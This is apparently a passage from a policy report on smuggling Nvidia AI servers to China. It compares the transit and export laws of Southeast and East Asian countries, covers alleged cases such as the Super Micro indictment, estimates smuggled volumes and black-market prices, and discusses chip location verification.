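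Suppose a distributor in Taipei owns ten B300 servers and has made no promises to anyone about them. It sells them to an AI company in Shenzhen that is on no blacklist, and every document correctly names the product, buyer and destination. The container goes from Kaohsiung to Singapore, changes ships there, calls at Port Klang in Malaysia and continues to Shenzhen. No shipper would realistically choose this route, but it lets both Singaporean and Malaysian law apply. Without an American licence, the distributor breaks American law as soon as the ship leaves Taiwan.

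In this case nobody has lied in Singapore, so there is no fraud. The servers' computing power does not put them on the strategic goods list, and a company that trains language models gives no particular reason to suspect a nuclear or missile programme. Customs officers could recognise a violation of American law from the papers and report it to BIS, but they would have no offence to charge under Singapore law.

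In Malaysia the servers need a transit permit if the first sentence of MITI's announcement is taken literally. If the distributor has not applied for one, the accurate papers make the case easy to prove, because they show what the goods are and where they are going. The distributor would have to argue that servers built in Taiwan are not of American origin, or that it had no reason to suspect a restricted activity and so Section 12 does not apply. If it gave 30 days' notice and received a permit, the transit would be lawful in Malaysia.

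If the papers falsely named a data centre in Johor as the end user, Malaysian officials would see an ordinary import, and the permit rule would not apply until somebody sent the servers out again. Singapore's prosecutors could bring a case over the lie only if it had enough connection with Singapore, for example because a Singapore company told it to the supplier or somebody repeated it to Singapore Customs. A lie told in Taipei to a Taiwanese supplier would probably not become a crime in Singapore just because the container changed ships there.

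## Indonesia, Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong as routes to China

Singapore and Malaysia have each found a law to use against people who send AI servers on to China. Indonesia and Thailand apparently had no permit rule that covered the servers when the servers allegedly passed through. Smugglers allegedly used Japan as a route despite its strict export controls. Hong Kong has an experienced customs service, but its government does not enforce other countries' controls.

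### Indonesia

Of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case, 50 went through Indonesia.

The servers probably needed no Indonesian export permit. Unlike Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, Indonesia has no general law on dual-use goods. Its separate laws on nuclear material, arms, and chemicals that could go into weapons don't cover AI servers. This applies both to servers that clear customs as imports and leave later and to those that only change ships in an Indonesian port.

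The finance ministry's customs service can still act against false papers, since Indonesian customs law punishes the use of forged or false customs documents with two to eight years in prison. But if the papers correctly described 50 servers and gave a Chinese destination, Indonesian officers had no obvious reason to stop the shipment. In addition, the false statements that matter most in the Keelung case were made in Taiwan, to Super Micro.

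A large chip order for Indonesia no longer looks unusual. The authority that runs Batam, a free trade zone near Singapore, is overseeing a US$5 billion investment in an AI data centre, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). Chinese companies have also used chips in Indonesia without moving them to China. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for remote use by INF Tech, a Shanghai company. This was lawful at the time, but at roughly 40,000 TPP per chip, the total would be more than seven times the limit that BIS set in November 2026 for data centres with Chinese customers.

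The government's first response to the November rule, which put Indonesia under an American licence requirement, was to review the likely effects, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). On 27 November the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures, which Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) describes:

- Ministries and agencies will agree on a single national position.
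- The government will keep enforcing its existing rules and strengthen governance to prevent misuse of digital infrastructure. It wants data centre operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computers for.
- Officials will ask Washington how the rule and its licences will work, so that companies that comply can keep buying chips.

Hafid said Indonesia "does not tolerate the misuse of digital infrastructure". The second measure could help with customers like INF Tech, but it would not have stopped the 50 servers, because they were on their way to China and no Indonesian data centre operator was involved who could have questioned anyone. None of the three measures requires a permit to send servers out of the country.

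The US government has not treated Indonesia as hostile. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology, but that he looked forward to working with Indonesia and Singapore on secure exports. When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, it listed none of them in Indonesia. One of them, PT Megaspeed International, has the "PT" prefix used by Indonesian limited companies, but according to Bot Mutiny the rule gives its location as Malaysia.

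### Thailand and the Super Micro indictment

The largest AI chip smuggling case so far apparently runs through Bangkok. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment filed two days earlier, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

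The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the machines in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

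Most reports give a figure of $2.5 billion, which is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The department's figure for servers that actually went to China is at least $510 million, and it covers only the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. At around $400,000 each, that would be about 1,275 servers, or 17 times as many as in the Keelung case. The period ends just when the AI Diffusion Rule would have started requiring licences for Thai buyers, so the group may have been hurrying to beat that deadline.

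Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 well before that. They audited it and paused shipments in October 2024, after sales to it jumped to nearly $100 million in one quarter. They paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, then ordered another review that summer, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

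For the August 2025 audit, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of real servers that had already gone to China. Company-1 also paid to entertain one of the auditors away from the site. A few days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. Prosecutors say the group reused some of the dummies for a BIS inspection, and that a security camera filmed Sun and a broker beforehand using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers.

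This kind of audit counts boxes, but the auditors would have done better to ask why the boxes were in a warehouse. AI servers lose value quickly, so a company that needs them puts them to use. $2.5 billion would buy about 6,250 servers at $400,000 each. Even at 10 kilowatts per server, about what an H100 machine draws, they would need more than 60 megawatts, as much power as a large data centre campus uses.

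#### Who Company-1 is said to be

The indictment does not name Company-1. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that it is OBON, a Bangkok company, and that Alibaba, the Chinese internet group, was one of several customers that received the servers. American authorities have not publicly accused either company of anything.

OBON is registered to trade in computers and computer parts and has a single director, according to Thairath. In May 2024 it announced a small data centre in Bangkok that would launch Siam AI, which later became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, also ran OBON until at least May 2024.

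Alibaba told Bloomberg that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, took no part in any smuggling, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Ratanaphon said he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI and that Siam AI was not involved. Siam AI said it imports chips for its own use, follows American export law and does not share an office with OBON. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, and building staff turned away a reporter who went to its official address.

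The identification therefore depends on anonymous sources, although Bloomberg found some support for it in trade data. OBON's imports under the tariff code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause and rose in April and May 2025, which matches the indictment's account of Company-1.

#### The state of the case

Supermicro points out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Bloomberg wrote in May that Chang had also pleaded not guilty. That is odd, because the Justice Department had called him a fugitive in March and he was still not in custody in December.

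On 8 October, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea proves nothing against Liaw, though Sun would be a valuable witness if he agreed to testify. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, attributes the delay to a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to Liaw's defence.

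### Thailand's own controls

When Company-1 was allegedly sending servers to China, Thailand did not require an export licence for any dual-use goods. It had passed a law in 2019 on trade in goods related to weapons of mass destruction, but the licensing rules came years later. Chambers' *International Trade 2026* (2026) reported that enforcement was due to begin in January 2026 with Category 0, which covers nuclear materials and equipment. Mondaq's *Thailand to implement new export licensing rules for dual use items* said every category was expected to follow by the second quarter.

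Thailand began requiring export licences for dual-use items on 30 July 2026, and so far only for Category 0, according to PwC Thailand's *Implementation of export control licensing requirement on Dual-Use Items (DUI)* (2026). AI servers would come under the electronics or computers categories, so exporters still need no Thai licence for them. PwC Thailand expects the government to add more goods soon.

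Thailand's licensing system could be useful if it covered servers. The Department of Foreign Trade requires a statement of end use and issues each licence for a single shipment to a single consignee. The exporter must notify the department before the goods leave and again within 30 days afterwards. Officials may also demand evidence that the goods reached the declared user. This power matters most for preventing diversion, and Taiwan's planned permits would need something like it. But adding the whole computer category would not be enough unless Thailand's list had an entry that described AI servers.

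In the meantime, the government has relied on customs checks and its control over investment incentives. After the reports about OBON, the Board of Investment, which grants tax breaks to investors, said it was working with customs towards "100% oversight" of electronics imports and exports. It also said it would refuse incentives to companies that only pass goods through Thailand, The Nation Thailand reported.

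These measures largely respond to the board's worry about companies that falsely label foreign goods as Thai to avoid tariffs. A server bound for China doesn't need a Thai label, and tax breaks matter little to a trader who can double its price by sending it to Shenzhen. Checking all electronics could still turn up servers, but customs officers would need legal grounds to hold one that was accurately described. The board added that Thailand must stay neutral and align its policies with both the United States and China, which leaves the country little room to enforce one side's controls against the other.

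Thai ministers have played down the American licence requirement of November 2026. The finance ministry said chips might take somewhat longer to arrive but the rule would help put the country's data centres in order, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, told the Thai newspaper Krungthep Turakij that the effect might be small because only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States. The same report also gives the share as 6–7%. Neither figure is a good guide to the rule's effect, because the rule also covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, which Thailand does not import from the United States.

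In The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), a Thai industry source predicts more disruption, saying that local operators will have to find out who owns each customer and whether it passes computing power on to others, and that projects that depend on Chinese tenants may be delayed. Megaspeed's Thai branch is also now on the US Entity List.

### Japan

Only eight of the Keelung servers allegedly went through Japan, but they are the hardest to explain because Japan is a close American ally with its own tough controls on chip technology. In 2023 it restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in line with US controls.

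Smugglers can exploit the trust that governments place in Japan. Even since November, sellers ordinarily need no American licence to ship AI servers there, and Taiwan can waive its own permits for approved companies' shipments. An exporter who falsely declares a Japanese address may therefore not have to apply to anyone, whereas a false address in Malaysia would now require an application to BIS. A smuggler needs only one company in Japan to do this. The organisers in the Keelung case had allegedly taken control of a Japanese firm in February 2025, months before they ordered any servers, so the consignee on the papers would have been a real business.

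Japan's export controls apply when the servers leave Japan for Hong Kong. The main law is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues the permits, and customs checks them at the port. An exporter needs a permit for goods on METI's list. It also needs one for most unlisted goods if it knows they may be used for weapons or if METI has told it to apply. Serious violations carry up to ten years in prison.

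Three things could still let a server through:

- The exporter classifies its own goods. If it describes a server as an ordinary computer, a customs officer has to notice the difference.
- The catch-all rule depends on military use. If a server meets no entry on the list, and the buyer in Hong Kong looks like a commercial company, the exporter can say it had no reason to apply.
- Goods that are only landed temporarily, on shipping papers that already name a foreign destination, are largely exempt from the permit requirement unless they are arms or there is concern about weapons of mass destruction.

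The last exemption would probably not have applied in the Keelung case, because the exporters allegedly declared Japan as the destination. Someone in Japan then had to make a new export declaration, and may have committed an offence there if it was false.

The eight servers had left before anyone intervened. *Taiwan Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Via Japan* (Hawkins and Wu, May 2026) reported that at least one shipment had already cleared Taiwanese customs when prosecutors detained the first three suspects. Taiwanese officials, not Japanese ones, stopped the rest of the order.

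Japan's government has reacted less visibly than those in Southeast Asia. The Next Web's *Taiwan suspects NVIDIA chips were smuggled to China* reports that Japanese and Taiwanese officials were comparing customs records to check the suspicion, and that nobody had named Japan as a knowing participant. The article should be read with caution, because it confuses the three men detained in Keelung with Liaw, Chang and Sun. Accounts of Taiwan's August indictment mention no charges in Japan.

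Customs records could show which company declared the eight servers for export to Hong Kong and how it described them. Japan has the legal power to find out, and a prosecution there would not need to rely on breach of trust.

### Hong Kong

Until 2020, the United States allowed exports to Hong Kong on easier terms than exports to mainland China. That year Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and President Trump ordered American agencies to end the special treatment. In December, BIS stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate export destination. Exporting AI chips to either place now requires an American licence, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in announcing the Super Micro indictment.

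Hong Kong remains a separate customs territory with its own trade controls. Its Import and Export Ordinance requires a licence to import, export or transship listed strategic goods. The Trade and Industry Department issues the licences, Customs and Excise officers enforce them, and the maximum sentence is seven years. On paper, this system is stronger than Indonesia's or Thailand's because it covers imports as well as exports.

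The list, however, follows the international export control groups and does not include the American TPP thresholds. Its main entry for computers counts calculations on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulations. An eight-chip B300 server performs only about 10 trillion of these a second, because Nvidia designed the chip for AI work at much lower precision. This is well below the limit, so the entry can fail to cover one of the most powerful AI servers on the market. A catch-all rule covers unlisted goods, but only for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them.

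The Hong Kong government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries. In October 2022, a yacht owned by a Russian businessman under American and European sanctions anchored in the harbour, and Chief Executive John Lee said the city had no legal basis to act. American export licensing rules are likewise a foreign government's requirements, so a company that ignores them breaks no local law.

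Singapore's government also declines to enforce unilateral controls, so that principle alone does not explain the difference between the two cities. Singapore prosecutes people who lie to get around the controls and helps American officials check companies. Hong Kong also has a fraud offence and a police force capable of enforcing it. But the city answers to Beijing, which regards the American chip controls as illegitimate, so a prosecution that protected them would be politically very awkward. The United States and Hong Kong also suspended their extradition arrangements in 2020, so a trader who stays in the city has little to fear from an American indictment.

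The risky part of smuggling a server to China is over once it reaches Hong Kong. By then the smuggler has already broken American law, no local official is looking for the server, and Shenzhen is a short lorry ride away.

### Comparing the four

A government has legal power if a rule lets its officials stop a server or charge someone over it. It has willingness if it wants to use that rule against shipments to China, and capacity if its officials could find the shipment.

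| Place | Legal power over AI servers | Willingness | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Weak: false customs papers, but apparently no export permit | Moderate, and directed at data centres | Limited: many ports and no licensing office for such goods |
| Thailand | Weak: export licences only for nuclear-related goods | Mixed: promises checks but wants neutrality | Growing: has had a working licence system since July 2026 |
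| Japan | Strong, with some uncertainty over unlisted goods | High on chip technology | High, but exporters classify their own goods |
| Hong Kong | Moderate: good licensing law, but a list that misses newer AI servers | Very low | High: small territory and experienced customs |

A lack of legal power best explains the Indonesian route. Nothing suggests that the government wanted the servers to reach China, but the law required no permit that its officers could ask to see. A short regulation like Malaysia's would create that requirement, although officers would still have to enforce it across an archipelago.

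Thailand had the same gap in 2024 and 2025. It is now easier to close there because the licence forms and the department already exist, so extending them to AI servers depends on whether the government is willing. A Thai licence for servers would mainly affect trade with China, Thailand's largest trading partner, and the Board of Investment has said that it wants to stay on good terms with both sides.

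Japan's capacity gap is a lack of information about which shipments to check. Its officials can recognise and stop a server if they have a reason to look, but a shipment from Taiwan to a Japanese company does not give them one. A message from Taipei that eight servers had just left for a company with no data centre would help more than new Japanese legislation.

Hong Kong's authorities are unwilling to stop these shipments, and better laws or training would not fix that. Foreign governments can blacklist Hong Kong companies but cannot make the city's customs officers open a container. The last realistic chance to stop a server on this route is therefore at the port before Hong Kong, which in the Keelung case was in Japan.

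## How many chips still get through, and what enforcement changes

Nobody counts smuggled chips as they enter China, so every total is an estimate from partial records. The best recent estimates are far larger than the quantities in the Keelung case.

### Estimates of the volume

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that smugglers had moved about 466,000 AI chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because some chips are much more powerful than others, it also gives the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of 8-bit operations. The central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

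The researchers combined two calculations. The first starts with cases described in indictments and press investigations, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If every known allegation were accurate, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and a rate of 25% would imply more than 1.1 million. The 25% comes partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to server smuggling.

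For the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China (probably between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers. This gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first calculation.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power on the list of known allegations, and no court has established how many chips reached China in either. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, about 50,000 chips. The missing chips may not be in China, so Epoch AI models the number that got there as anywhere from zero to 50,000.

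Epoch AI also calculates some entries from dollar amounts. It lists about 15,600 H100s for the Singapore fraud case, which is what $390 million buys at $25,000 each. Singapore's prosecutors have since brought charges over 917 servers, which would hold 7,336 chips. If those servers account for most of the money, the entry is about double what it should be, though correcting it would barely change Epoch AI's total.

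Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the CNAS figure as a starting point for 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the CNAS work, so an error in the assumptions about dealers could affect all three.

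Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 128,000 chips at $25,000 each, or 64,000 at $50,000. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers can declare their goods truthfully in China, where the law does not forbid the trade. But customs figures also differ for innocent reasons. China usually records where imported goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong may count as Malaysian in Chinese statistics and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysian ones.

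C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips identified in documents. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. They are more useful as evidence of who buys the chips than of how many get through, since even a small number could matter to a weapons laboratory.

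| Estimate | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Court records, press investigations and dealer sales | 466,000 chips by the end of 2025 | Nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures | About $3.2 billion over two years | The two countries may record one shipment differently |
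| C4ADS, September 2026 | Purchasing and shipping records | 56 chips, and shipments worth $13.4 million | Misses chips that the records do not name |
| CNAS, June 2025 | Model based on known cases | About 140,000 chips in 2024 | Very wide range, and now out of date |

None of these estimates relies mainly on seizures, which can rise just because officers open more containers.

### The 592 chips in proportion

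The figure of 592 chips for the Keelung case assumes eight per server. The Chinese technology site 快科技 gives eight for Nvidia's own B300 server, and Super Micro's standard B300 model also has eight.

Most of the 74 servers apparently left Taiwan in 2026, so Epoch AI's total does not include them. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or about 770 a day. At that rate, the Keelung shipments equal roughly 18 hours of smuggling. Measured by computing power, they equal about a day's worth, because a B300 does more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

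At that pace, the authorities would have to stop 28,000 chips a year to reduce the flow by a tenth. That is 3,500 servers, or a case the size of Keelung's every eight days. Prosecuting small groups one at a time is unlikely to achieve this. But if a few large buyers account for most of the trade, as the known cases suggest, shutting down one of them could stop more chips than dozens of smaller prosecutions.

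### What B300 servers cost in China

Chinese dealers have raised their asking prices for B300 servers sharply in the past year. Dealers told the Financial Times, as cited by TechNews, that a server cost about 4 million yuan around December 2025. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, gives prices for April, September and October. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports late-November offers of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. The table converts yuan at seven to the dollar, except for June, where the source gives dollars.

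| Date | Asking price in China | American price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | – | – |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan ($790,000–$1 million) | – | – |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.1 million) | – | – |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | About $550,000 | 4.4 |
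| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | – | 5–6 |

The two American prices may cover different configurations, so the ratios are approximate.

A premium this large shows that the controls have some effect. If anyone could ship a B300 to Shenzhen, traders would do so until the prices were similar. But the premium doesn't show how many servers arrive, because it would rise whether smugglers delivered half as many or buyers wanted twice as many.

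An asking price also doesn't prove that anybody paid it. 财经杂志 followed a broker, Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August because of talk that B300 servers were in stock there. On his third day he heard that a seller was staying at a hotel, where he found 40 or 50 people waiting, all middlemen like him. Two months later he had not completed a deal. When several brokers pass on the same offer and each adds a margin, one server can make the market look busy.

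Rental prices are somewhat better evidence, because a customer who rents a server needs a working machine. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that B300 rents in China had risen by almost 10% since mid-November. Over roughly the same period, the US rent fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Shenzhen resellers also said that B300 servers had sold out and buyers had to settle for older models.

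High prices also make smugglers more willing to risk losing shipments. Someone who buys servers for $400,000 each and sells them for $1.1 million, as in June, covers the purchase cost if 36% of them arrive. At October's prices, 23% would be enough. This calculation leaves out bribes, freight and the risk of prison, but it shows why seizures alone may not end the trade. If officers catch more servers, the price goes up, so each server that gets through earns more.

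### Fewer chips or different routes

The argument that crackdowns reduce supply rests on what buyers did in 2026. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were also adapting graphics cards made for video games. Companies would probably not do this if they could easily find newer chips. The timing is also consistent with the argument, since the American case against the Super Micro group became public in March and Taiwan's first searches followed in May.

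However, Beijing may have caused part of the squeeze. James also mentions a customs freeze, and 快科技 reported that Chinese authorities were regulating the chip trade more closely while encouraging companies to buy domestic products. If Chinese officials held up servers at the Chinese border, that part of the squeeze should not be attributed to foreign prosecutors.

The opposing argument is that smugglers just switch to other countries. The known routes run through Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Japan, Vietnam and India, and the American licence requirement of November 2026 covers only the first three. A trader who can no longer use Johor can register a company in Hanoi. The Keelung group's switch from Indonesia to Japan is weak evidence for this argument, because the organisers had allegedly taken over their Japanese company before they ordered any servers and may have planned several routes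 from the start.

Restricting rentals to Chinese companies could also increase the number of chips that physically reach China. After the November rule restricted data centres with Chinese customers, thousands of B300s came up for resale, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). One marketplace, GPU Mart, attributed a surge in sales to the rule. If some operators are selling chips that they can no longer rent to Chinese companies, smugglers may be able to buy them.

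Better data could help settle the argument:

- **Trade gaps across the whole region.** If the gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures closes and no similar gap opens for Vietnam, India or Japan, supply has probably fallen. If another gap opens, the route has moved.
- **Imports compared with electricity use.** A country that imports 5,000 AI servers should have data centres drawing at least 50 megawatts to run them. A sudden rise in imports without a matching rise in power use would point to a new hub.
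- **The age of chips in China.** Investigators could compare serial numbers with Nvidia's production dates. If they keep finding chips made after a crackdown, smugglers have found another way in.
- **How long the shortage lasts.** Displacement should cause a brief rise in prices, which then fall as new routes open. A lasting shortage suggests that smugglers cannot easily replace the old ones.

By the fourth test, enforcement currently appears to have worked to some extent, since prices rose for almost a year and dealers ran out of stock. But this shows only that supply has not kept up with demand. Smugglers may have delivered more chips in 2026 than in 2025 and still left more orders unfilled. Epoch AI's main estimate stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch says only that the disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow since then.

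Licensed sales make the prices harder to interpret. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the January 2026 licensing policy could permit exports of up to one million chips. That is more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Actual sales have been much slower. Fadilpasic reported in September, in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026), that Nvidia had almost no market share in China for months before it sent some chips there under tight conditions. If licensed H200s arrive in large numbers, demand for smuggled ones should fall, and a lower price would not mean that smuggling had become easier.

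Chinese companies that lost access to rented computing power in overseas data centres in November now have more reason to buy hardware, so the latest price rises may have little to do with enforcement. Prices from before mid-November are therefore better evidence of the crackdowns' effect.

The American government has not said how it would judge success. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion. Without a published starting figure, officials could call almost any later result an improvement.

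### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

For years Nvidia maintained that smugglers were not getting its most advanced chips into China. But on 3 December 2026, CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he regretted to say that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

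Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was improving its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain in which other companies build and sell the finished machines. That description is accurate, but Nvidia also approves buyers and helps inspect their sites, so it is closer to the final customer than he implies.

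Huang also said Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed when the company refused, during a site visit, to let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). This led Nvidia to halt sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. NPR says Huang learned of the American investigation in 2024, while The Straits Times says he became aware of possible diversion in 2025. Both could be true, but neither explains why Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed in the meantime. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

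In March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the commerce secretary to investigate whether Huang's earlier denials had misled officials who were deciding on licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, the chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all related records (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

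The reported testimony includes no estimate of how many chips smugglers have moved. Nvidia could improve the public estimates considerably by publishing what it knows, such as the number of chips it has failed to find at customers' sites.

### Checking where a chip is after the sale

Chips that can verify their location could help if Nvidia cannot track them through the supply chain. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use some method of detecting diversion. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the act was part of the House's annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

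The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods and give it up to a year to impose one, so electronic tracking would not necessarily be required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip.

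Smugglers have allegedly beaten the first two already. Flying Tiger signed a false statement, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly filled warehouses with dummy servers before an audit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, when they should be random or at very short notice so that nobody has time to prepare. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the alleged use of dummy servers supports the point.

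#### How a timing check works

The signal-based method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known location, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a server is supposed to be in Osaka and a landmark there gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 km away, or 750 km if part of the signal went by radio, which is faster than fibre. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre.

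Congestion, firewalls and indirect cable routes can delay a chip's response and make the chip look farther away than it is. A chip that is where its owner says it is might therefore fail a test, although repeating the test and using the fastest response would help. A smuggler can also add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster than physics allows, so delay alone cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Osaka.

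How well this works depends on geography. Johor is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so even a crude measurement would distinguish the two. Taiwan is much harder because Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is about 250 km from Taipei, closer than the southern Taiwanese city of Kaohsiung. With a single landmark in Taipei, a slow response from Kaohsiung might look the same as a fast one from Fuzhou, so Taiwan would need several landmarks.

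The method has other limits. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, and a missing response could mean that the chip is in storage, faulty or smuggled. An attacker who extracted the secret key could respond from another place, though this should be difficult if the hardware protects the key well. A company in Shenzhen can also use a chip over the internet while the chip stays where it is supposed to be.

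A timing check would not have stopped the first large shipment in the Keelung case either, because it detects a chip's absence only after the chip has gone. But if the 64 servers in the second transaction had missed their checks, Nvidia and Super Micro would have had a reason to hold back the 64 in the third transaction.

#### Objections from Nvidia and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, describing the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, but in December 2025 the company said it had developed optional software that could estimate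 a chip's location from network delays. That makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is impossible.

In August 2025, Nvidia publicly objected that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number. It does not have to reveal a customer's data or shut down on command. The objection still has some merit, since any extra code can contain mistakes and a government that gets location checks may later ask for more. Congress could limit these risks by specifying in law what the signal may contain and letting outside experts examine the code.

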